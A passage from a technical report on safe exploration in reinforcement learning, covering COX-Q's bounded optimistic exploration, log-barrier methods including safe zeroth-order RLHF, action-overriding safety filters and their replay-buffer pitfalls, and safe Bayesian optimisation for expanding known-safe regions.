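| Falls (s < 0) | Any | η, the full length |
| Rises (s > 0) | Within the limit (r ≥ 0) | The smaller of η and r/s |
| Rises (s > 0) | Above the limit (r < 0) | 0 |

If s is exactly zero, the rule also sets the length to zero.

Suppose the covariance and KL bound are as before, the direction is (1, 0), the predicted cost is 9.7 and the limit is 10. The predicted cost rises by 1 for each unit the action moves in that direction. The full step of 0.5 would bring the predicted cost to 10.2, so COX-Q shortens the step to 0.3, which brings it to exactly 10. If the predicted cost had started at 9.4, the agent could have taken the full step.

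The rule limits only the mean action. The agent still adds its usual noise, which in this example has a standard deviation of 1. With the mean at the limit, half of the sampled actions have a predicted cost above 10, and about 16% have one above 11. (A separate regulator that scales the final action would also reduce the noise.)

Small increases can also add up, because the critic predicts the cost of shifting one action and then following the target policy, while the exploration policy shifts later actions too. Suppose the delivery robot has a discounted limit of 1.0 and a predicted cost of 0.9, and every shift raises the prediction by 0.1. Each shift passes the check, but with γ = 0.975, a long series of them adds 0.1 / (1 − 0.975) = 4, for a total of 4.9.

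COX-Q also applies the same d regardless of how much cost the current run has incurred. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead derives a threshold for each action from the remaining budget and time.

### Adjusting the maximum step from recent training cost

COX-Q's second control adjusts δ, which sets the maximum step, using the average measured cost of recent transitions in the replay buffer. It is meant to allow longer steps while this average is below the limit and shorter ones when it is above.

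A smaller δ also reduces the extra noise that OAC's length formula adds. The formula scales any gradient, however small, up to a full-length step. Near the best action, the gradient is close to zero and its sign keeps changing, so the mean action jumps back and forth.

The published formula does the opposite of what Li and colleagues intend. It chooses the δ that minimises

δ × (d − average recent cost)

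When cost is under the limit, the bracket is positive and the smallest δ is optimal, so the steps shrink when the agent still has budget left. An implementation needs the opposite sign. It also has to measure the cost and the limit on the same scale. For the delivery robot, it should compare the average cost per step with 0.025, which is the limit of 10 divided by 400 steps, not with the discounted limit of 1.0.

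The adjustment can make a large difference, because Li and colleagues set the maximum δ to 6, which allows a shift of about 3.5 standard deviations.

### Learning values with truncated quantile critics

All these calculations depend on the critics. COX-Q trains five reward critics and five cost critics, each of which predicts the distribution of total future reward or cost as 25 or 32 quantiles. To form the training target for cost, COX-Q pools the quantiles from all five cost critics, sorts them and can discard the lowest few. For reward, it can discard the highest few.

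Suppose the pool has ten values: 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 11. Their average is 4. Dropping the two lowest raises it to 5, so the critics learn a more cautious estimate.

CAL's margin vanishes when its critics agree, but truncation raises the cost estimate whenever the pooled quantiles are spread out, even if every critic predicts the same spread. Truncation therefore also overstates the cost of actions whose outcomes are merely random. It has no effect if all the critics predict a cost near zero everywhere, which is the usual problem when costs are rare.

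Li and colleagues discarded low cost quantiles only in their speed-limit tasks. They discarded no quantiles in the navigation tasks, where they found that too much truncation could hold back learning because both rewards and costs are sparse. In those tasks, the policy and the multiplier use a cautious estimate of tail cost, averaged over the worst half of the quantiles, much as WCSAC does. In the driving tasks, they truncated only the reward estimates.

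### Results on simulated robots

The Safe Velocity benchmark has four simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward and incur a cost of 1 for every step above a speed threshold. Li and colleagues trained each method ten times per robot. COX-Q learned faster than the on-policy methods, and its test cost soon fell to nearly zero. Its training cost stayed near or below the limit, especially in the middle and later parts of training. Each of the other off-policy methods had higher training costs on at least one robot.

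The paper's main text gives the limit as 5 per 1,000 steps, but its appendix and table of settings give 25, so the absolute level of cost is uncertain. The humanoid result is also weak evidence about safety, because none of the other methods learned to walk fast enough to reach the speed threshold, which kept their costs close to zero.

The Safe Navigation tests used five tasks in which a robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box among hazards. The limit was 10 per 400 steps, and there were again ten training runs. COX-Q's returns matched or exceeded those of the other off-policy methods, with the clearest gains on the two car-button tasks and the pushing task. On-policy methods stayed within the limit but had much lower returns.

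COX-Q's training and test costs ended below the limit in these tasks. But early in training, its critics underestimated cost, and the agent exceeded the limit in both training and testing. Bounding the step could not prevent this because the bound relied on the critics' estimates.

### Training accidents and test collisions in driving

The driving tests used the SMARTS simulator. The vehicle had to overtake on a two-lane highway, or turn left and change lanes at an intersection or T-junction without traffic lights. Colliding, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side each incurred a cost of 10, and the cost limit was 0.01.

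Predicted cost is nearly always above such a low limit, so COX-Q took a full step if it would lower the average cost estimate and no step otherwise. Li and colleagues switched off the adjustment of δ, which would have shrunk the steps to zero. These results therefore test the corrected direction and the all-or-nothing step, but not COX-Q's use of recent training cost.

The table shows unsafe events (collisions and leaving the road) during 512,000 training steps, excluding the first 5,120, and collisions in 2,000 test runs. This version of ORAC uses COX-Q's critics, so the two methods differ only in how they explore. CAL also uses different critics.

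| Scenario | CAL, training | CAL, test | ORAC-style, training | ORAC-style, test | COX-Q, training | COX-Q, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,544 | 186 | 3,215 | 97 | 1,665 | 99 |
| Intersection | 739 | 23 | 3,589 | 18 | 1,123 | 12 |
| T-junction | 1,675 | 36 | 3,837 | 28 | 1,794 | 21 |

In all three scenarios, COX-Q had more unsafe events than CAL in training but fewer collisions in testing. At the intersection, it had 52% more unsafe events and 48% fewer collisions. In the other two scenarios, it had only 7% to 8% more unsafe events but still 42% to 47% fewer collisions. ORAC-style exploration was also riskier than CAL in training and had fewer collisions in testing.

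Riskier exploration did not always produce a safer policy, however. ORAC-style exploration caused far more events during training than COX-Q, yet it also led to more test collisions at the intersection and the T-junction. In overtaking, the two had almost the same number of collisions, but the ORAC-style policy often ran out of time. Among the runs that did not time out, it collided in 8.7% and COX-Q in 5.0%.

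If the training had taken place on real roads, the operator would have to weigh the extra accidents during training against those avoided later. At the intersection, COX-Q had 384 more unsafe events than CAL during training, but 10 fewer collisions and off-road events in 2,000 test runs. At that rate, it would take about 77,000 runs after deployment to offset the extra training events, compared with about 16,000 for the T-junction and 2,700 for overtaking. In a simulator, training accidents harm nobody, so the reduction in collisions and off-road events during testing matters more.

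These comparisons are tentative because each driving method was trained only once. At the intersection, chance variation in the test runs alone could explain the difference between 12 and 18 collisions, and the difference between 12 and 23 is borderline. For overtaking, the difference between 99 and 186 is too large to come from test variation alone, but another training run might still have produced a different policy.

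Li and colleagues also describe cost designs that failed. When episodes continued after an accident, a vehicle that had left the road could stay there until time ran out, which filled the replay buffer with useless unsafe transitions. When the cost function penalized collisions more than leaving the road, the vehicle learned to drive off the road to avoid the higher penalty. Costs based on near misses, such as a short time to collision, sped up early learning but led to worse final policies.

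### Where the bound on exploration mattered

Li and colleagues tested two simpler versions of COX-Q on four of the robot tasks to separate the effects of the critics from those of the exploration method. Both versions kept the quantile critics, but one had no optimistic exploration and the other used ORAC-style exploration. Both still earned higher returns than the competing methods, so most of the gain in return came from the critics.

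In Safe Velocity, moving faster earns more reward, but breaking the speed limit incurs cost, so increasing the reward often increases the cost too. Both kinds of optimistic exploration raised the training cost, but COX-Q's bound kept it within the cost limit.

In Safe Navigation, all three versions performed about the same. Hazards are sparse, and the reward and cost gradients conflicted in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps (fewer than 2% in the pushing task). Without a conflict, COX-Q and ORAC choose much the same direction. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimated cost is the main obstacle in these tasks. They suggest prioritised or hindsight replay as remedies, although hindsight replay adds no new evidence about danger.

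The same group's next method, *COP-Q*, also focuses on value estimates. Li, Zanger and colleagues (2026) argue that separate safety margins for reward and cost can make an agent too cautious about reward. Their method keeps the full margin on cost and uses the correlation between the critics' reward and cost predictions to adjust the margin on reward. In three of four navigation tasks, it matched ORAC's returns without optimistic exploration, and its costs ended below or close to the limit. Each result comes from six training runs. The method became unstable in a test with a sparse, yes-or-no safety signal, so it still needs enough unsafe examples.

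### Sizing policy updates by the remaining margin

COX-Q's bound depends on the accuracy of its cost critic. Other methods limit how much each update can change the policy, and some come with a proof that the policy stays within its cost limit throughout training. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) redefines the distance between policies so that each update can reach only safe ones, but its practical version still has to estimate the expected cost.

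Another approach adds a log barrier to the objective:

expected reward + b log h

Here h is the margin by which the policy's cost stays below its limit, and b is a small positive weight. As h approaches zero, the logarithm falls without bound. In the gradient, the barrier has the same effect as a Lagrange multiplier of b/h. With b = 0.05, the multiplier is 0.1 at a margin of 0.5 and 1 at a margin of 0.05. This multiplier rises before the cost reaches the limit, whereas an ordinary one rises only after the cost exceeds it.

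The barrier works only if no update is large enough to cross it. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, combine the barrier with a step size that depends on the margin between the expected cost and its limit. They prove that, with high probability, every policy during training satisfies the limit. The number of samples their method needs grows as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the permitted error in the final policy, compared with 1/ε⁴ for a leading method that satisfies the limit only on average.

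Ni and Kamgarpour assume that the agent can observe its rewards and costs. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extended the approach to systems that learn from people's judgments. A language model, for example, might have to become more helpful while its average harmlessness score stays above a threshold. The algorithm never sees either score, only yes-or-no answers from evaluators. Each update has three steps:

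1. The current policy produces a set of responses, and evaluators judge whether each one is acceptable. The algorithm converts the share of positive answers into an estimated margin and subtracts an allowance for error.
2. The algorithm makes small random changes to the policy's parameters. Evaluators compare the new responses with the originals for helpfulness and harmlessness. From these comparisons, the algorithm estimates which changes would improve each score. ("Zeroth-order" means that it estimates gradients by trying such changes.)
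3. It moves the parameters in the direction that most improves the barrier objective, by a distance of at most

   h / (√(M h) + 2β)

Here h is the cautious estimate of the margin from step 1, β is a cautiously high estimate of how fast the margin changes in that direction, and M bounds how much this rate can change. If M = 0.5 and β = 0.25, a margin of 0.5 allows a move of 0.5, and a margin of 0.02 allows a move of 0.03. A second cap, not shown, ensures that the barrier objective improves.

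Chen and colleagues' formula resembles COX-Q's r/s, since both divide the remaining margin by the rate at which it could shrink. COX-Q uses the result to shift one action, and the shift can use up the whole predicted margin. Chen and colleagues use theirs to update the whole policy, and each update can use up at most half of the margin.

Repeatedly halving the margin could still stop progress. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the only safe step at the boundary has length zero, so a convergence proof must also show that the barrier keeps the policy some distance from the boundary.

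### What the guarantee assumes

Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm runs satisfies all the limits, including the randomly changed ones in step 2. Ni and Kamgarpour's guarantee covers only the main sequence of policies. The stronger proof rests on these assumptions:

- Training starts from a known policy that satisfies every limit with some margin.
- The probability of each answer depends on the underlying scores through a known, smooth and strictly increasing function.
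- The algorithm can generate two responses from the same random numbers, so that they differ only when the two policies do.
- A small change in the parameters has a limited effect on the policy's choices, with known bounds.
- Near a limit, there is always some change to the parameters that improves every nearly violated constraint at once, at no less than a minimum rate.

The algorithm also needs enough responses and evaluators, a small barrier weight and small random changes. Proving that it reaches a nearly optimal policy requires two further conditions on the class of policies.

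Even then, the limit is a soft constraint, as this report uses the term. It applies to an average over prompts and responses, so a policy that satisfies it can still produce harmful answers to some prompts.

The guaranteed distance from the limit, or margin, can be tiny because it shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints. With three constraints and b = 0.05, the guaranteed margin is at most about 0.0000005. In a small test problem with those settings, the lowest margin of any policy was about 0.05.

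Chen and colleagues compared their method with a primal-dual one on that small problem, which has six states and three actions, and on a language model with three billion parameters. They trained each method ten times on the small problem and three times on the language model. The figures for "unsafe policies" count policies in the main sequence.

| Test | Unsafe policies, barrier | Unsafe policies, primal-dual | Result, barrier | Result, primal-dual |
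|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small problem, low noise | 0% | 66.6% | 0.58 below the best reward | 0.08 below |
| Small problem, high noise | 0% | 68.9% | 0.93 below | 0.18 below |
| Language model | 0% | 43.5% | Helpfulness 2.74 | Helpfulness 2.94 |

The best possible reward in the small problem is 5.31, and staying safe reduced the reward by 11% with low noise and 18% with high noise. The language model started with a helpfulness of 2.39 on a scale from 0 to 5. The primal-dual method's higher score came partly from unsafe policies, but its safe ones still averaged 2.86. More precise estimates narrow the gap because they allow longer steps. Doubling the number of comparisons in the small problem reduced the lost reward from 0.58 to 0.48.

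These experiments used simulated evaluators instead of people. A program generated their answers from known scores, using the function that the theory assumes. The language-model test needed about 520,000 answers per update, or 157 million over 300 updates, although it trained only eight parameters. The number of answers required rises steeply with the number of parameters, so training a whole language model this way would be impractical.

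The runs also used estimates in place of the constants that the proof requires. Chen and colleagues measured how sharply the scores curved and set M to five times the largest value they found. In the small problem, they took those measurements along the training runs. An engineer starting a new system would need a reliable bound before the first update, when the only policy known to be safe is the initial one.

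## Overriding risky actions

An engineer can also leave the policy alone and add a safety filter that checks each action before the robot executes it. The filter compares the proposed action with a rule or a prediction and replaces it if the risk looks too high. This works from the first step of training, when the policy is still close to random. But the robot then sometimes executes an action that its policy did not propose, and what the critics learn depends on which of the two actions is stored in the replay buffer.

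*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts filters with hard guarantees into three types. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a verified one, such as braking. Projection executes the verified action closest to the unsafe one. Masking lets the policy choose only among verified actions.

### Projecting onto a linear limit

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, introduced a very cheap form of projection. A neural network predicts how an action a will change a measured quantity c̄, such as a temperature or a position, over one step:

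c̄(s′) ≈ c̄(s) + g(s)ᵀa

The network's output g(s) gives the sensitivity to each component of the action, and the quantity must stay at or below C. If the proposed action μ would exceed C, the shortest correction runs directly against g. A correction of λg lowers the prediction by λgᵀg, so the filter executes

a = μ − λg, with λ = max(0, (c̄ + gᵀμ − C) / gᵀg)

For example, suppose the delivery robot may advance at most 1.5 metres in the next half-second, and its policy outputs a speed of 5 metres per second. With g = 0.5, c̄ = 0 and C = 1.5, the predicted advance is 2.5 metres, which is 1 metre over the limit. That gives λ = 1 / 0.25 = 4, so the filter lowers the speed to 5 − 4 × 0.5 = 3 metres per second.

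The formula is exact only if at most one limit applies at a time. It also accounts for only the next step, but a heavy robot may need longer to stop. Dalal and colleagues therefore made the filter start correcting some distance before the real boundary.

They trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, ending any episode that broke a constraint. Then they trained agents to steer a ball or a spaceship to a target without touching the walls. In ten runs on each of four tasks, they counted no violations with the filter during test episodes, which alternated with the training ones. The count excludes the random episodes at the start. Penalising the agent for going near a wall led to many violations at all six margins they tried.

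Varied data mattered more than accurate predictions. Dalal and colleagues found that repeating one random action throughout each episode, rather than choosing a new one at every step, made the network's predictions more accurate but the filter less effective.

### Vetoes and recovery policies

A learned critic can also block actions. *Learning to be Safe* and later work on conservative critics, which deliberately overestimate risk, use a critic to reject any action whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. Like any cost critic, the critic needs examples of failure to train on.

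*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) adds a second policy that takes over after a veto. This recovery policy learns only to lower the predicted risk, while the task policy learns only to earn reward. The risk critic and the recovery policy both start from offline data that includes violations, which people can collect under supervision by steering the robot towards obstacles. On a task where an arm had to pull out one block without toppling others, the method used 20,000 offline transitions. It still worked well with 1,000, but not with fewer.

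In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. Over three training runs on a real surgical robot, it achieved about three times as many. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the method had detected the risk but failed to prevent the violation.

A fixed threshold causes trouble in places that are already risky. If even braking has a predicted risk of 0.2, a threshold of 0.1 rejects everything. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, compare the proposed action with a backup policy instead. Their algorithm, SAILR, intervenes if

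Q_risk(s, a) − Q_risk(s, μ) > η

where μ now stands for the backup policy and η is a small threshold. With η = 0.001, SAILR allows a turn with a risk of 0.2 where braking is equally risky. Where braking has a risk of 0.01, it blocks a turn with a risk of 0.09, although the fixed threshold would have allowed it.

The backup policy has to be safe from the starting state, but not from every state. If the risk estimates are conservative enough, the chance of failure with the filter exceeds the backup's estimated risk by at most η/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.975, this margin is 0.04 when η = 0.001. It is 2 when η = 0.05, which makes the bound uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

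The filter can also block the best policy. If that policy would trigger an intervention with a discounted probability of 0.05, the learned policy can lose up to 10% of the highest possible return, plus any error from imperfect learning.

### Scaling actions and checking their direction

More recent filters try to preserve more of the policy's choice. Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, train a "regulator" that multiplies each component of the action by a factor ρ between 0 and 1. It minimises

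β Q_c(s, ρa) − w log ρ

The first term favours low predicted cost. The second grows without bound as ρ approaches zero, which keeps the regulator from simply stopping the robot.

Suppose the predicted cost is kρ for a single action component. Setting the derivative to zero gives ρ = w/(βk), up to a maximum of 1. With the best settings in the researchers' tests, β = 10 and w = 0.0015, a slope of k = 0.00025 gives ρ = 0.6 and cuts a speed of 5 to 3. A slope of 0.01 cuts the same speed to 0.075. At these settings, the cost critic could almost stop the robot by wrongly predicting a small cost.

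The regulator learns from costs as they occur, so it needs no model or offline data. But it relies on smaller actions being safer, which is false for a robot that has to accelerate out of a lorry's path. Smaller actions were safer in the tests, because the simulated robots incurred costs only for moving too fast.

On a walking robot, one version of the regulator incurred 126 times less cost during training than PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier, the largest gap in the results. The same version incurred about a third of the cost of Safety Editor, a method that trains a second policy to rewrite unsafe actions, but another version incurred about twice the cost of Safety Editor. On the four-legged robot, a different competing method earned higher returns than both versions. Each result comes from three training runs.

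*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu et al., 2026) improves a filter called ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold). ATACOM lets the robot move freely along a boundary but shrinks the part of its motion that points toward the boundary. The original version also shrinks motion away from the boundary, so a robot that gets close has trouble leaving.

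The directional version computes how fast each constraint value would change under the proposed action, after compensating for drift (the robot's existing motion). It ignores any constraint that the action would move the robot away from. If the filter shrinks motion across the lane's edge to 30%, a 10 cm move towards the lane becomes 3 cm, but a 10 cm move away from it is unchanged.

In 15 runs on each of several air-hockey and drone tasks, agents with directional constraints learned faster and usually performed better. Violations stayed close to zero, although they were slightly higher in the first epochs. The safety guarantee requires a perfect model in which the control input affects the motion linearly. The air-hockey model left out the motors and the low-level controller, which may explain some small violations. When the agent had to learn the constraints from data, the directional version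 helped in a task with velocity control but made no clear difference with acceleration control.

### Storing the proposed or the executed action

Suppose the policy proposes a speed of 5, the filter lowers it to 3, and no cost follows. If the buffer records the proposed speed, the cost critic learns that driving at 5 is safe.

The error can also cause the filter to allow risky actions. Suppose the filter blocks any action with a predicted cost above 1, and the critic correctly predicts a cost of 6 for speed 5. Each overridden step adds a record of speed 5 with zero cost. With a step size of 0.1 and no later costs, each update reduces the prediction by 10%. After 18 updates the prediction is about 0.9, so the filter lets the robot drive at speed 5.

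Suppose the task policy proposes a speed of 5 and an override lowers it to 3. If the buffer records 3, the cost critic learns the cost of the action that was executed. But the task policy may keep proposing 5, because it never learns what happens when it does. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that their agent rarely completed its task when the task policy trained on executed actions. They therefore use two buffers, one with proposed actions for training the task policy and one with executed actions for training the risk critic and the recovery policy.

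Dawood and colleagues store only the executed action, and their agents do learn, but their updates also pass the policy's new actions through the regulator before the critics evaluate them. The same applies to the next action in a temporal-difference target. If the reward critic has data only on speed 3, worth 6, but extrapolates a value of 9 for speed 5, an update that skips the regulator will use the extrapolated value.

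Even with the right bookkeeping, the policy may get no signal to change. Proposals of 4, 5 and 8 all become 3, so they all lead to the same reward and the same next state. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They compare two ways of training with a projection filter:

- The filter counts as part of the environment, and the critic evaluates proposed actions. An accurate critic gives the same value to every speed above 3, so nothing pulls the policy back. An inaccurate critic may still happen to slope the right way.
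- The filter counts as part of the policy, and the critic evaluates executed actions. Training has to pass gradients through the projection, and changing a proposal from 5 to 5.1 doesn't change the executed speed. The gradient is therefore exactly zero in that direction.

In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, but with suitable remedies that approach matched or beat the other across a range of tasks. They also prove that the two approaches produce identical updates for on-policy algorithms that learn only state values, such as A2C.

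The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, so that smaller excesses lose less reward. For example, if the penalty is half the squared difference and actions are corrected to 3, proposals of 4, 5 and 8 lose 0.5, 2 and 12.5 units of reward. SAILR penalizes overridden actions more harshly by recording each one as ending the episode with a reward of −1.

A penalty also changes what the agent is trying to achieve. If the filter is too cautious, the agent learns to avoid safe actions. The penalty should affect the reward and not the recorded cost. Otherwise, the cost critic would count harm that never happened.

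| What the buffer stores | What the cost critic learns | What the task policy learns | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 5, no cost | 5 is safe | Proposing 5 works as well as 3 | Accidents without the filter |
| Speed 3, no cost | 3 is safe, nothing about 5 | The value of 3 | It may keep proposing 5 |
| Speed 5, no cost, reward penalty | 5 is safe | To propose less than 5 | False cost predictions remain |
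| Both, with a penalty on 5 | 3 is safe, if it ignores the record for 5 | To prefer 3 to 5 | Mixing up the two records |

The safest choice for an off-policy agent is to store both the proposed and executed actions in each transition, along with an intervention flag and the real reward and cost. The engineer can then train the cost critic on executed actions and the task policy on proposed actions with a penalty. Krasowski and colleagues note that learning from executed actions suits on-policy methods less well, because those actions did not come from the current policy.

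Markgraf and colleagues tested five learning algorithms on a pendulum and a simulated drone. All three types of filter kept the agents safe. Replacement performed best on average, and penalizing interventions improved performance further. They cite earlier work, including experiments on real drones, in which proportional penalties often beat constant penalties or none.

### Missing data near the boundary

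When the filter blocks an action, the data cannot include that action's outcome, however careful the records are. Suppose the policy's proposed speeds follow a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the filter allows speeds up to 3. The filter then corrects about 500 of every 1,000 proposals. Projection changes those speeds to exactly 3, braking changes them to 0, and choosing a random safe speed spreads them evenly between 0 and 3.

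Random replacement gives the most varied data, but none of these filters allows a speed above 3. If danger actually starts at 4, the buffer contains no examples of harm or of the harmless speeds between 3 and 4. A filter with a wider margin excludes even more harmless speeds.

Recovery RL partly avoids the problem because it keeps its offline examples of violations and adds new transitions to them. An engineer can also run short supervised trials just outside the filter's limit, or turn off the filter in a simulator. Loosening the filter in small steps on the real robot is riskier, because the critic's predictions just beyond the limit are extrapolations.

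### When the agent relies on its filter

An agent has little incentive to stop proposing unsafe actions if it never experiences their consequences. In one experiment by Wagener and colleagues, a simulated running robot had to keep part of its body within a height range. A simple filter predicted the height after the next action and handed control to a backup when needed. There were no violations during training, but the learned policy was consistently unsafe once the filter was removed.

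Penalizing the agent for interventions was not enough to prevent this. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the robot could reach states where the filter would block every available action. In those states, the penalty could not teach the agent a better choice, and the reward it had earned on the way would sometimes outweigh the penalty. Filters that planned several steps ahead led to policies that were safe without a filter.

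Two measurements can reveal this dependence. The first is how often the filter intervenes over time. In Dalal and colleagues' work, the filter intervened less and less as the agent learned to avoid walls by itself. The second is the difference in results between tests with and without the filter, which an engineer should run in a simulator. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Agent | Interventions early in training | Interventions late in training | Test cost with filter | Test cost without filter |
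|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns to be safe | 30% of steps | 2% of steps | 0 | 0.3 |
| Relies on its filter | 30% of steps | 28% of steps | 0 | 40 |

A constant intervention rate can have other causes. Exploration noise near the limit triggers the filter however good the policy is, and measuring the rate with the noise switched off removes this effect. A filter that blocks harmless actions also keeps intervening, but in that case the policy commits few extra safety violations when tested without the filter.

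Relying on the filter may be acceptable if it stays on after deployment, but it is then the robot's only protection, so a fault in it can leave the robot unprotected. Some filters also need so much computation that they can run only during training.

### A guide that explores before the task is known

The policy that takes over can also add varied data. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, a "guide" first learns in a simulator or laboratory, where accidents are acceptable. It receives safety costs but no task reward, and a bonus for the distance it moves at each step encourages it to travel widely within the cost limit. Guides with this bonus covered more ground than guides trained only to act randomly.

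A "student" then learns the real task with two kinds of help:

1. The student starts each run. After the first step that incurs a cost, the guide takes control until the run ends.
2. The student earns a bonus of β log π_guide(a|s) for actions the guide would be likely to take. The weight β is the Lagrange multiplier, so the bonus is strong while the student is unsafe and fades as it becomes safe.

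Suppose the guide would turn left with probability 0.5 and drive straight on with probability 0.05. With β = 2, turning left gives the student 4.6 more units of reward than driving straight on. With β = 0.1, the difference is only 0.23.

The guide's data may not resemble the student's behaviour, so the algorithm weights each transition by the student's probability of taking that action divided by the guide's. An action with a probability of 0.1 for the student and 0.5 for the guide gets a weight of 0.2. The algorithm keeps all weights within set bounds.

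The guide gives the student a way to move around safely but no knowledge of the goal. The guide's safety carries over only if its setting and the student's have the same actions, and an action leads to the same future cost in both. The guide's cost limit must also be no higher than the student's. A guide that learned on dry ground in a simulator would lose its safety guarantee on a wet road, where braking takes longer.

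In tests on three navigation tasks, with ten runs each, only this method and a rival whose expert already knew the task kept the average cost within the limit throughout training on the real task. Training did not stay safe on the two harder tasks when the guide's share of control was gradually reduced.

Data from both the guide and the student were necessary. With the guide's data alone, training was safe but the student did not learn a safe optimal policy. With the student's data alone, the student ended up safe but exceeded the limit early in training. Even with both, the guide steps in only after a cost has occurred, which is too late if the first contact does lasting damage.

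### Do filters need knowledge the agent lacks?

Filters can give hard guarantees only with a model that covers every relevant danger. Krasowski and colleagues, whose methods do not apply without such a model, therefore accept part of the obvious objection that an agent able to recognise unsafe actions in advance would not need to explore so carefully.

However, knowing what to avoid usually takes much less information than knowing how to do the task well. If the robot can slow down by 1.5 metres per second every second, it can stop within a distance x from any speed up to √(2 × 1.5 × x). When it is one metre from a parked lorry, this limit is about 1.7 metres per second. The rule requires a distance sensor and a braking test, but no knowledge of the best route to the library. The model can also be crude, as long as it overestimates the range of possible outcomes.

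| Filter | What it needs | Where an engineer might get it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear projection | The effect of one action on a measured quantity | Logs with varied actions |
| Veto or recovery policy | Examples of violations | Supervised trials or a simulator |
| SAILR | A backup policy and an estimate of its risk | A braking controller and a model of the robot |
| Action scaling | Costs during training, and smaller actions being safer | Tasks with limits on speed or force |
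| ATACOM | Equations of motion and known constraints | Technical specifications and a map |
| Guided exploration | A training environment with matching actions and costs | A tested simulator |

The reply is convincing for hazards that someone can describe or demonstrate. It is weaker for the unknown alley, because a braking rule does not reveal a loading yard and a learned critic has no data on it. Even for known hazards, engineers can often guarantee only that the robot will not cause a collision, so a lorry can still hit a robot that has stopped correctly.

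For the delivery robot, the engineer could therefore build the braking rule and the map of the service lane into a fixed filter. A learned critic could block additional actions but could not approve any that the filter rejects. If the critic made a mistake, the robot might be too cautious or miss a new danger, but it would keep the filter's protection against known dangers.

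## Widening the set of policies known to be safe

A fixed filter never lets the robot do more than it could at the start, even if most of the actions it blocks are harmless. To widen its choices safely, the robot has to use data from permitted behaviour to predict how harmful untried behaviour would be.

### Why reward alone does not widen the choice

Suppose the delivery robot has learned a model of its own movements, and several versions of the model fit the data. The robot may use a route only if the expected cost is at most 10 under every one of those versions.

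| Route | Gain per run (m) | Plausible cost | Model uncertainty along the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 200 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Gravel back street | 150 to 170 | 3 to 9 | 6 |
| Gravel park path | 240 to 260 | 4 to 15 | 8 |

The park path is the best route, but its cost could be 15, so the robot isn't allowed to use it. Of the other two routes, a reward-maximising robot always takes the detour. Optimism about reward doesn't help, because even the most favourable estimate for the back street is only 170 metres. The robot therefore never learns how it brakes on gravel, and the park path stays forbidden.

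If the robot drove the back street 20 times, it would lose at most 1,000 metres. If those runs narrowed the park path's plausible cost to between 5 and 8, the robot could then use the path and gain at least 40 metres more per run than on the detour, making up the loss within 25 runs. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about algorithms that pursue only reward: the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set, and the agent has to expand the set to reach it.

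### Safe Bayesian optimisation

The idea comes from tuning a few settings, such as the gains of a controller, when a bad setting could do damage. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, which dates from 2015. SafeOpt measures safety by a value that must stay above a threshold h, so high values are good, unlike high costs.

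SafeOpt starts with at least one setting that is known to be safe. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each untested setting a predicted value μ and an uncertainty σ, which is small near tested settings. The true value should lie between μ − βσ and μ + βσ, where β controls how cautious the interval is. SafeOpt also uses a Lipschitz constant L, the most that the value can change per unit of distance. Another setting at distance D from a safe one is also safe if

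lower bound − L × D ≥ h

For example, if a gain of 1.0 has a lower bound of 3, the safety threshold h is 0 and the Lipschitz constant L is 5, then every gain between 0.4 and 1.6 is safe. SafeOpt next tests the most uncertain safe setting that could be the best one or could show that more settings are safe. Settings that could show this are called expanders, and SafeOpt may test them even if they perform poorly.

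### A known-safe area that grows

A robot has to travel to each new state, and it may be unable to come back. SafeMDP, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016), therefore also requires that the robot can reach a new state from the known-safe area and has a safe way back.

In the grid below, each cell has a safety margin that must not fall below 0. The robot measures a cell's margin to within 0.5 by visiting it. Margins differ by at most 2 between neighbouring cells, so the robot can certify a visited cell's neighbours if the cell's measured margin is at least 2.5. The table gives the true margin of each cell and, in brackets, the round in which the robot can certify it, assuming measurements equal the true margins.

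| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | 3 (start) | 3 (round 1) | 2 (round 2) | 1 (never) |
| Row B | 3 (round 1) | 4 (round 2) | 3 (round 3) | 1 (round 4) |
| Row C | 1 (round 2) | 2 (round 3) | 1 (round 4) | −1 (never) |

The known-safe area grows from 1 cell to 3, 6, 8 and finally 10. The robot never enters C4, which is unsafe. It never enters A4 either, although A4 is safe, because no visited cell has enough margin to prove it.

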